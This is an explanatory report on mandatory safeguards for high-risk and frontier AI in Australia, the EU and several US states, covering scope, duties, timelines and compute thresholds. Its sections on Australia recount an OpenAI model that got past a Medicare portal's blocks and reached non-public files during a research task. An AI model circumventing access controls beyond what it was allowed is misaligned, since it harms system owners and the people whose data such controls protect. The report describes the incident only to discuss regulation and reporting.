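# Mandatory safeguards for high-risk and frontier AI, and how organisations can prepare for them

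## What mandatory AI safeguards are and where they apply

A mandatory AI safeguard is a legal duty to take a stated precaution when developing, supplying or using artificial intelligence (AI). A company might have to test a product before selling it, or report a problem to a government agency within days. Many companies already take such precautions by choice, but a precaution becomes mandatory once a law names who must take it and gives a public body some power over those who don't. In Australia, these safeguards are often called "guardrails", the term used in a 2024 government proposal.

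Australia is also an example of how quickly governments have moved away from purely voluntary measures. An earlier Australian Government policy statement, *Keep Australians safe*, treated existing law as the foundation for handling AI risks and added voluntary guidance for businesses. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised "mandatory" safeguards and a new safety regulator (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026), but the promise has not yet become law.

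### Regulating a use and regulating a capability

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system is an AI system that the law regulates because of what people use it for, regardless of how sophisticated it is. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page explaining the law, gives as examples CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 30. Even a crude formula that scores applicants by their resemblance to past hires would determine which applications no human reads, and the people at the bottom of the ranking would probably never find out why they were there.

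A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and the law regulates it because of what it can do, regardless of what people use it for. An everyday example is the model behind a popular chatbot, which one person might ask for a recipe and another might use to repair a company's payroll code.

EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) gives the Australian government's account of an incident on 18 June 2026. An OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines circumvented blocks on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. Little harm resulted. Albanese said the model obtained no personal details, and the files held aggregate data that has since become public. But no sensible list of high-risk uses would have included looking up medicine spending.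 The risk came from the model's ability to get past a website's defences, which it would have had in any other task.

The choice between use and capability also affects when a rule applies. A rule about hiring software need not apply until somebody sells or installs the software, but a rule about capability has to apply to the developer during training or at release, before anyone knows what users will ask of the model. Capability is also hard to measure. Anyone can check whether a program sorts CVs, but deciding whether a model is among the world's most capable takes judgement. Several laws therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, as a stand-in for capability.

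The EU covers both high-risk and frontier AI in one statute. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Frontier models are the most capable of these. American states tend to use separate laws. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts New York's frontier law, which addresses catastrophic risk, with most state AI laws and bills, which address issues such as bias and discrimination.

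In a speech reported by the law firm Maddocks, Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, separated near-term, everyday harms from the "structurally novel" risks of frontier AI. This differs slightly from the European division because Charlton's everyday harms include online safety as well as automated decisions about people. Ministers also plan to address many of the everyday harms by adapting laws that cover more than AI. Their July priorities include privacy reform, safety at work and "surveillance pricing", where a seller sets a price using what it knows about the individual buyer (Fraser, 2026).

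Both kinds of rule can apply to the same product. If a software firm builds its CV sorter on a frontier model, frontier rules cover the model, high-risk rules cover the finished product, and a different company is responsible for each.

### Developers and deployers

In that example, the AI company is the developer of the model. The software firm is the developer of the CV-sorting system because it supplies that system under its own name, even if it has never trained a model. The employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. EU law calls the developer a "provider". A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system and uses it on its own customers is both developer and deployer.

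Terms vary in meaning between jurisdictions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses "deploy" to mean making a frontier model available to a third party, which is something a developer does. A compliance officer who reads the Illinois text with the European meaning in mind could easily assign a duty to the wrong company.

People also disagree about which of these organisations should carry the duties. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complained that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which are often weaker and badly placed to spot or prevent a risk. This is persuasive for defects in the model itself, since an employer has no practical way to inspect a model's training. The argument is weaker for how the model is used, because only the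 employer knows what the job needs and whether its recruiters ever overrule the ranking. The committee's principle is that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm, which for hiring software seems to mean both developers and employers. The EU's rules cover both developers and deployers.

### Practices, standards, duties and general law

As a precaution, a recruiter might reread a sample of the applications that software ranked too low for anyone to see. The work is the same in every country, but the consequences for an employer that skips it depend on what kind of rule, if any, applies.

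An AI safeguard may be voluntary, which means a company breaks no law by ignoring it. Companies follow voluntary safeguards because they think them wise or because some guidance recommends them. Australia's National AI Centre publishes such guidance, with six "essential practices" for organisations that adopt AI.

A technical standard is more exact. A standards body writes it, and an auditor can check a company against it. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, describes an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, records and reviews for AI. Following a standard is also normally optional, but a law can give it legal effect. Under the AI Act, a developer is presumed to meet a legal requirement if it follows the matching "harmonised" standard, which is one that European standards bodies have prepared at the Commission's request and the EU has published in its Official Journal.

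This only helps if the standards exist. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the delay is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk duties. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. It points developers of those models to a code of practice instead, but following the code brings no presumption of compliance.

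A binding duty makes the check compulsory. An employer that skips it commits a breach even if the software never wronged a single applicant.

General law, by contrast, applies to everybody, whatever technology they use. If the CV sorter marks applicants down for being women, discrimination law already makes the employer responsible, and privacy law limits what the employer may do with applicants' data. Consumer law covers a chatbot that misleads a customer about a refund, and workplace safety law covers a rostering system that schedules dangerously long shifts. Some general law is preventive (workplace safety law has long required employers to reduce risks in advance), but much of it is used only after someone has suffered a loss, noticed it and complained.

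In its earlier policy, the Australian Government broadly considered existing laws sufficient. It described its technology-neutral laws as strong and cited a Treasury review, which found that buyers of AI products have the same consumer protections as buyers of traditional ones. The European Commission objects that often nobody can find out why an AI system reached its decision, so a rejected applicant may be unable to prove unfair treatment even when the law prohibits it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights adds that people often don't know AI is affecting them at all, and it calls the UK's legal landscape "patchy and confused".

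The best argument for duties specific to AI seems to be the difficulty of proving harm. A right to sue is little use to people who can't discover that they have grounds to sue, and mandatory testing and record-keeping would produce the missing evidence. General law is probably adequate where victims can plainly see the harm, as with a faulty product.

Frontier models pose a different problem for general law. Offences of unauthorised computer access usually depend on what a person intended, and no one appears to have told OpenAI's model to break into anything. EconoTimes reports that the government's review of the Medicare incident recommended examining changes to criminal law, including a possible "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could make a company liable without proof that a person intended the intrusion.

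### The five parts of a regime

A complete regime of mandatory safeguards has five parts, whether it regulates uses or capabilities.

1. Scope. The law has to define the systems, models and organisations that it covers. A company outside the definition can ignore the rest.
2. Required precautions. These are the things a covered organisation must do, such as assessing risks or protecting a model against theft. For frontier developers they often include a safety framework, a written account of how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models.
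3. Outside checking. Someone other than the developer tests the model or checks the developer's safety claims, which is what "independent evaluation" means. High-risk systems may instead need a conformity assessment, a documented check that a system meets the legal requirements before anyone supplies it. In some cases the developer may carry out that assessment itself, so the name alone doesn't guarantee an outsider.
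4. Reporting. A reportable incident is an event involving an AI system that an organisation must report to an authority within a set time.
5. Enforcement. Some authority needs the power to investigate, and to fine a company or order it to act.

Some companies publish safety frameworks and invite outside testers without a law requiring it. Legal requirements probably make the most difference to reporting and enforcement, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI did not alert the Australian government to the June intrusion until September, when it sent a message to a generic inbox that staff check once a day. The government's review later recommended considering mandatory reporting with time limits.

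Two regimes can also be very similar but differ on one part. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois goes a significant step beyond California and New York in outside checking, because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

### Where things stand in December 2026

A government announces a duty, a legislature enacts it, and the duty starts to apply, sometimes years later. News reports tend to conflate these stages, but anyone planning for compliance needs to distinguish them.

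Australia has announced duties for frontier AI but has not yet made them law. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes them as plans, and Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* places them within the government's proposed Australian AI Standards legislation. In July, Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the legislation was expected to reach parliament in early 2027, but the government named no date on the day of the November announcement. A parliamentary committee on AI has since handed down its final report, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space", but the EU, California and South Korea already have binding rules in force.

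Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that its framework and audit duties begin a year later. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so readers may need to check which version they have. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendments as a substantial overhaul that brought the act close to California's.

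Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three state laws. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, because the laws are largely harmonised and frontier developers release their models nationwide. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers, with the Illinois audit as the main exception. The New York Law Journal (2025) had already said that New York's law went no further in substance than California's.

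Congress has passed no equivalent law. The main federal instrument is an executive order of 11 December 2025, which directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order does not itself repeal state laws, and Illinois enacted its act seven months later despite the Trump administration's opposition. Democrats were preparing federal AI bills in November 2026, according to EconoTimes.

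The UK still relies on existing law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, but its recommendations are not binding. South Korea has a single statute, the AI Basic Act, while China has issued separate regulations for particular kinds of AI service.

| Regime | Legal status | Main date | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Frontier duties announced, not law | Bill expected in early 2027, no date fixed | Information Age; EconoTimes |
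| European Union | Enacted and partly in force | 2 August 2028, full effect | European Parliament |
| California | In force | January 2026 | New York Law Journal |
| New York | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027 | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
| Illinois | Enacted, not yet in force | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
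| US federal level | No statute on high-risk or frontier AI; executive order against state laws | 11 December 2025, date of the order | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| United Kingdom | No dedicated AI statute; existing law applies | None set | Joint Committee on Human Rights |
| South Korea | In force | 22 January 2026 | Text of the AI Basic Act |
| China | Separate regulations in force | 15 August 2023, for generative AI services | Text of the Interim Measures for generative AI services |

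## Australia: from ten proposed guardrails to six duties for frontier companies

The Australian Government has proposed binding AI rules twice in just over two years. In September 2024 it suggested ten "mandatory guardrails" for developers and deployers of high-risk systems, then set them aside in December 2025. In November 2026 it announced six duties for frontier companies, which leave out most of the organisations the earlier plan would have covered.

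### The ten guardrails of 2024

*Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a consultation paper from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, set out the first plan. An earlier consultation had persuaded the government that companies' voluntary commitments alone could not prevent harm. Suing after harm occurs is slow and often expensive, so the department wanted duties that apply before a product reaches anyone, as Australia already has for medicines and medical devices.

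An organisation developing or deploying a high-risk system would have had to:

1. Publish an accountability process, stating who is responsible for what, what training staff receive and how the organisation will comply.
2. Run a risk management process that looks for harm to individuals, groups and society before anyone uses the system. Some risks might be severe enough that the organisation should reconsider the use altogether.
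3. Protect the system from attack and govern its data. Training data would have to be lawful, representative and fit for purpose, and the organisation would have to disclose its sources.
4. Test the system before release and monitor it afterwards. The developer of a facial recognition system, for example, would check its accuracy for different social groups.
5. Make sure a human can understand the system and intervene. Where nobody can realistically supervise it in real time, somebody must be able to review a decision later and reverse it.
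6. Tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, and when they are dealing with an AI system. Organisations would also make their best efforts to ensure that others can detect AI-generated content.
7. Give people a way to complain about the system or challenge its decisions, with enough information to make the challenge meaningful.
8. Share information along the supply chain. Developers would explain a system's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers, who would report incidents back to them.
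9. Keep records that authorities can inspect. Organisations training large state-of-the-art models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have to disclose those training runs to the government.
10. Carry out a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market, then repeat it periodically and after any change that affects compliance. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could do the assessment.

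A firm selling hiring software would have had to test its ranking of applicants for bias, document the training data and carry out the conformity assessment. The employer using the software would have had to train the recruiters who supervise the ranking, watch for new problems, tell applicants about the software and handle their complaints. The department gave the complaints duty only to deployers, such as the employer, which seems right because a rejected applicant knows the employer's name but may never learn the software firm's.

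The department wanted each duty to fall on whoever has the information and control to carry it out. Control depends partly on how the developer releases a model. A developer that offers a model online from its own servers can still change it, whereas anyone can alter their own copy of an openly released model. The department did not settle how far a deployer could adapt a model before becoming its developer. It also admitted that record-keeping could be a major burden for small businesses, and suggested simpler documentation for them.

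### Deciding what counts as high-risk

The department proposed principles instead of a fixed list of high-risk uses. An organisation would consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, including defamation and effects of similar weight, such as losing access to housing or finance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
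- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law

It would then weigh the severity and extent of those harms. Software that decides whether someone is suitable for a job would be high-risk. Rostering software could be, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance data probably would not be, and neither would software that unlocks a phone by recognising the user's face.

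The EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill of the time listed high-risk uses instead. A list is easier to apply, but it can catch harmless software in a listed field, so the EU needed exceptions for things like narrow procedural tasks. Principles avoid that problem by leaving the judgement to each organisation. However, an organisation could take its own precautions into account when weighing severity, so a company confident in them might conclude that its system was not high-risk, and would save money by doing so. The department recognised that some people might want more certainty, and asked whether to add a list.

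General-purpose models needed separate treatment because nobody can foresee all their uses. The department proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model, which it defined as any model that people can use or adapt for a variety of purposes. Read literally, this definition includes small language models that run on a laptop. But the department also said the category covered only "advanced, highly-capable" models. It asked whether a narrower test would work better, such as a training compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or the advice of a scientific panel. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to do adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

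Most highly capable models came from overseas, so the department put a lot of weight on matching foreign rules. It did not want developers to face a separate set of requirements for a fairly small market.

### Three ways to legislate

The guardrails needed a law behind them, and the department offered three options.

The first option was to amend existing laws one at a time. Businesses and regulators already know these laws, and a company working in a single sector would avoid duplicate rules. But regulators might define AI differently, and some might never act. Checks before release would be possible only where a regulator's existing law allows them.

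The second option was framework legislation. One statute would set out the common definitions and guardrails, but they would bind nobody until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing penalties. This would make the wording consistent but leave many gaps in coverage, since a law that covers only the users of a product would still not cover its developer.

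The third option was a dedicated AI act, enforceable in its own right, with an independent regulator. It would cover developers directly and could exempt sectors such as medical devices that already have equivalent rules. The main drawbacks were possible duplication and the time and money needed to set up a regulator. The department did not choose an option, but according to its analysis, only the third would reliably cover developers.

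Consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) called the consultation paper "thoughtfully prepared". In their submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the academics Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) agreed with the government that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

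### The retreat to existing law

In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence backed the third option, dedicated legislation for the whole economy covering high-risk uses of AI. It wanted principles to define high risk, along with a non-exhaustive list of examples that included general-purpose models, such as large language models.

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, took the opposite view. In an interim report in August 2025, it urged the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing gaps in existing law. The commission supported AI-specific regulation only where the government could not adapt existing frameworks and technology-neutral rules would not work. It worried that premature rules would discourage companies from adopting AI, which it estimated could add about A$116 billion to the economy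 over a decade.

Looking for gaps before filling them is sensible. The A$116 billion estimate is much weaker evidence against guardrails, though, because it covers all the gains from AI, not just those that guardrails would prevent. That loss could be small, and guardrails might even increase the gains if public distrust is keeping businesses from using AI. The department had argued in 2024 that low trust was slowing adoption.

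The government largely sided with the commission. Its National AI Plan of December 2025, which includes the *Keep Australians safe* policy, did not take the ten guardrails forward. It relied on existing law, voluntary guidance and a new AI Safety Institute. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton said the institute's purpose was to evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support timely action on risks.

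### The return to binding rules in 2026

Seven months later the policy changed again. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, Albanese called AI "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media" (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI. What will that look like?*). He announced national standards for AI and an Office of AI inside his own department. The office is to coordinate the design of the standards and bring together AI work from across government, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

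Dangerous models were a secondary concern in these standards. Information Age led its report with energy rules for data centres and payments to Australian creatives, and quoted Albanese's warning against leaving national security to "foreign monopolies". In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described the standards as building on the government's existing expectations for data centres, and promised to protect working conditions, communities and the environment. The frontier duties have therefore been added to a legislative project that began with much broader aims, which may affect how much attention they get when parliament debates the bill.

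The week after the speech, Ayres, Leigh and Charlton published AI safety priorities. Fraser's list of them includes the privacy, workplace and pricing measures already described, a "digital duty of care" for AI and digital services, and a framework for automated decisions by government. The ministers presented the priorities as a way to speed up existing work.

The government announced the frontier duties on 10 November, in a release called *New Australian AI safety and security protections* and at a press conference in Canberra. By then it had learned of the Medicare portal breach, which probably explains why the duties concentrate on security and reporting. But the breach can't explain the whole change of policy, because Albanese had promised legislation two months before OpenAI told the government about it.

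Under the plan, a frontier company would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
2. assess and manage serious risks from its models
3. allow independent evaluation of its models
4. notify the government rapidly of incidents
5. publish its safety framework
6. keep its practices up to date

Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. According to White, a new regulator would enforce them and work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles expects the plan to increase cooperation with the government's cyber security agencies.

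On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach. This does not commit it to introducing criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, because the review asked it only to consider them, as Xinhua notes.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on AI delivered its final report later that month. The committee wants Australia to go its own way, as Dynamic Business put it. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, which supported alignment with other countries because separate rules cost global developers more. The committee can't bind the government, but ministers could adopt its recommendations when they write the bill.

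### What survived from the 2024 plan

| Subject | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 duties | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems; all general-purpose models | Frontier companies | Much narrower |
| Accountability | Publish roles, training and compliance plans | Publish a safety framework | Partly carried over |
| Risk management | Known and foreseeable risks to people, groups and society | Serious risks from models | Carried over for serious risks |
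| Data and security | Data quality, data sources and cyber security | Security controls at every stage | Security kept, data duties dropped |
| Testing | Organisations test and monitor their own systems | Independent evaluation | Outside scrutiny added |
| Human oversight | A qualified person can intervene | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Notice to the public | Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content | No equivalent | Dropped |
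| Right to contest | Deployers handle complaints and challenges | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Incident information | Deployers tell developers | Developers tell the government | New recipient |
| Records | Keep technical records; disclose large training runs | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Conformity assessment | Before release, possibly by the developer itself | Independent evaluation, timing not settled | Replaced in part |
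| Keeping up to date | Monitor systems and repeat assessments | Update practices | Partly carried over |
| Regulator | Existing or new, depending on the option | Dedicated AI safety regulator | Settled in favour of a new body |

People subject to automated decisions lose the most from the change. Under the 2024 plan, an applicant rejected by hiring software would have known that AI was involved and could have challenged the result. The November duties give that applicant no protection and apply to the employer only if it is a frontier company.

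Other reforms may restore some of this. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) points to separate privacy rules that take effect on 10 December 2026. These require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect someone. A general statement in a privacy policy is much less useful to an applicant than being told that software rejected them, and it gives them no right to challenge the decision. The planned framework for automated decisions by government might include such a right, but it would not help people dealing with private employers or banks.

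For frontier models, however, the new plan is stronger in two ways. Developers would have to let someone else evaluate their models, whereas the 2024 proposal allowed them to assess themselves. Incident reports would also go to the government. Under the 2024 proposal, deployers were meant to notice problems and tell the developer, which would have achieved little in the Medicare case, where the developer's own model caused the incident and the developer already knew more about it than anyone else.

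It is harder to understand why the duty to disclose training runs is missing. That duty was the only guardrail meant to ensure that the government learned about a powerful model while the developer was still building it. The bill may include a similar duty under risk management or independent evaluation, but the announcement doesn't require one.

### What the government has yet to decide

According to EconoTimes, the government describes frontier AI companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models. This is enough to identify the largest American laboratories, but the limits of the category are unclear because the government has not announced a compute threshold or a capability test. "Most advanced" is also relative, so a company could fall outside the definition because its competitors improved, even if its own model was still just as dangerous. Telecompaper describes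 the framework as applying to companies that develop and operate frontier models. It is unclear whether that includes a cloud provider that only hosts another company's model.

Penalties are equally vague. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports a promise of "significant penalties", and Mills notes that the government has yet to specify the civil penalties. The amount matters because a fine that would ruin an ordinary Australian business might not affect the decisions of companies this large. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the government as trying to punish firms for poor safety without discouraging investment. EconoTimes reports that the government says the duties will build trust and so attract investment. This is plausible for a company that already runs a serious safety programme and would have few new costs.

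The incident reporting duty doesn't define an incident or set a deadline. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, wants reporting to occur "immediately", according to White, but a workable law has to specify when the reporting period starts. The government also hasn't said who would choose or pay the independent evaluators, or whether they would get access to a model before its release.

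All of these answers depend on a bill that the government has not published.

### The argument over existing law

One side of the debate, which includes the Productivity Commission and the National AI Plan, holds that general law already covers most harm from AI and that existing regulators know their industries. On this view, a separate AI act would duplicate their rules and might quickly become outdated.

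Some good evidence for this position comes from the 2024 paper itself, which gives two examples of regulators addressing AI without needing an AI act. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, asked the search industry to revise a code of practice to account for generative AI. The resulting code came into force in March 2024 and requires search engines to take steps against AI-generated material such as child sexual abuse images. The medicines regulator has issued guidance for medical software that may include large language models.

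The Department of Industry, Science and Resources held the other view in 2024, as did Angus and colleagues and the Senate committee. The department pointed to three gaps besides the difficulty of proving harm. Many laws assume that a human made the decision, few rules govern how developers train models, and the remedy may be weak or indirect even where someone has a legal right.

The search engine code worked because the Online Safety Act already provides for enforceable industry codes to prevent harm. Its success doesn't really rebut these points, because many other regulators have no comparable power over AI. An anti-discrimination body, for example, generally cannot require a developer to test hiring software before selling it.

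The government accepted that existing law is inadequate for frontier models when it announced the November duties. For hiring, credit and other high-risk uses, it still prefers to amend existing laws one at a time, which is close to the first option in the 2024 paper. The department judged that this approach was likely to create different rules for different sectors and leave people unprotected in the gaps between them. It might work if the reforms to privacy, consumer and workplace law take effect together and use compatible definitions.

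## Which systems, models and companies are covered

The EU defines high-risk systems mainly by listing uses. Laws on frontier models mostly use training compute to determine which models they cover, and some American states add a revenue threshold.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Under the AI Act, one category of high-risk system covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, where EU product law already requires an outside body to assess that product, as with many medical devices. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 narrowed this category. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a feature that only assists users or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

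A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. The entries are narrower than these headings. For example, they include pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance.

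A system on the list can still escape the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Article 6(3) of the act gives four situations where this can apply:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment.
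- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that copies details from CVs into a standard form would probably qualify for the exception. Software that ranks job applicants would not, even if a recruiter makes every final decision. The exception never applies to a listed system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work.

Developers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, but they must register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to abolish this requirement in the 2026 amendments, but Cooley reports that the Parliament and member states kept it and simplified the procedure. They were probably right to keep it, because authorities would otherwise have no easy way of finding out which developers had exempted themselves.

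Classification also depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the developer describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an assistant as high-risk if its developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't change this if the marketing contradicts it, for example if the terms forbid hiring decisions but a sales video shows a manager shortlisting candidates.

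The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, and advises any company that disagrees with it to keep a written record of its reasons. The Commission has said it will adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

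Coverage also depends on when a system reached the market. The Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027, and Orrick notes that they will cover a system already on the market only if it is substantially modified after that date. Cooley adds that this exemption applies by type and model, so a developer can keep selling new copies of an old design. This gives developers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid substantial changes afterwards, which may not be good for the people the system assesses. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

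### How a list compares with principles

In some cases the principles in Australia's 2024 proposal would lead to a different result from the EU's list. For example, they could have covered rostering software that ignores an employee's caring duties. The EU's list, in Annex III, covers software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, so a program that only matches staff numbers to opening hours is probably outside it. A car insurance pricing model that charges people in poor districts more is not on the EU's list, but an assessor applying the principles might well be concerned about it.

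The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new act, but it can add a harmful use only after someone has noticed it.

The usual argument for a list is that it gives companies certainty, but the EU's experience only partly supports this. The Commission's draft guidelines run to 451 numbered paragraphs, and companies still have to judge whether their system materially influences a decision. In practice, the EU combines a list of uses that need attention with a judgement about risk in some individual cases. The Australian Senate committee also recommended combining the two, but the EU's version seems better, mainly because a developer that relies on its own judgement has to register the result.

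### Thresholds for frontier models

The AI Act has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which is roughly its equivalent of a frontier model. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as its test results and number of users.

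California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer with annual gross revenue over $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, so a large group can't avoid the heavier duties by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. It also covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to pass the threshold, so it can apply before the model is finished.

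Some descriptions of New York's law give a test that the 2026 amendments repealed. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), for example, describes an earlier version of the law, which applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations. Australia has not yet chosen a threshold of any kind.

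The last column of this table applies each threshold to a model that took 2.4×10^25 operations to train.

| Law | Training compute | Company size | Model trained with 2.4×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, as a presumption | No revenue test | Covered unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Not covered |
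| New York | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Not covered |
| Illinois | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Not covered |
| South Korea | At least 10^26 | No revenue test for the safety duties | Not covered |

### Estimating a model's training compute

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate it:

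operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these active parameters are counted.

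The model in the table has 200 billion active parameters (2×10^11), and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens (2×10^13):

6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25

This is more than twice the EU threshold but about a quarter of the American one. The developer would need to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

The formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards its successes. That stage can take a lot of computing because the model has to generate the attempts. The formula also omits the computing used to generate synthetic training data, and some of the extra computing needed to process very long texts.

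The legal definitions count more than pretraining. New York and Illinois include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, and a recital of the AI Act also mentions synthetic data. The example model would cross the 10^26 threshold if its later training took another 7.6×10^25 operations, just over three times as many as its pretraining. The formula is best treated as a minimum, and a company whose estimate falls just below a threshold shouldn't rely on it.

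Outsiders also have to guess the inputs. In a LessWrong forum discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov describes an earlier guess that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. The formula then gives about 3×10^26 operations. When Anthropic published new information in December 2026, Nesov revised the guesses to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7×10^25. Both sets of guesses were plausible, but they put the same models on opposite sides of the American threshold. A regulator applying such a threshold therefore needs the developer's real figures.

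### Whether compute still identifies the frontier

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. These models therefore stay below the threshold even under the broader legal definitions.

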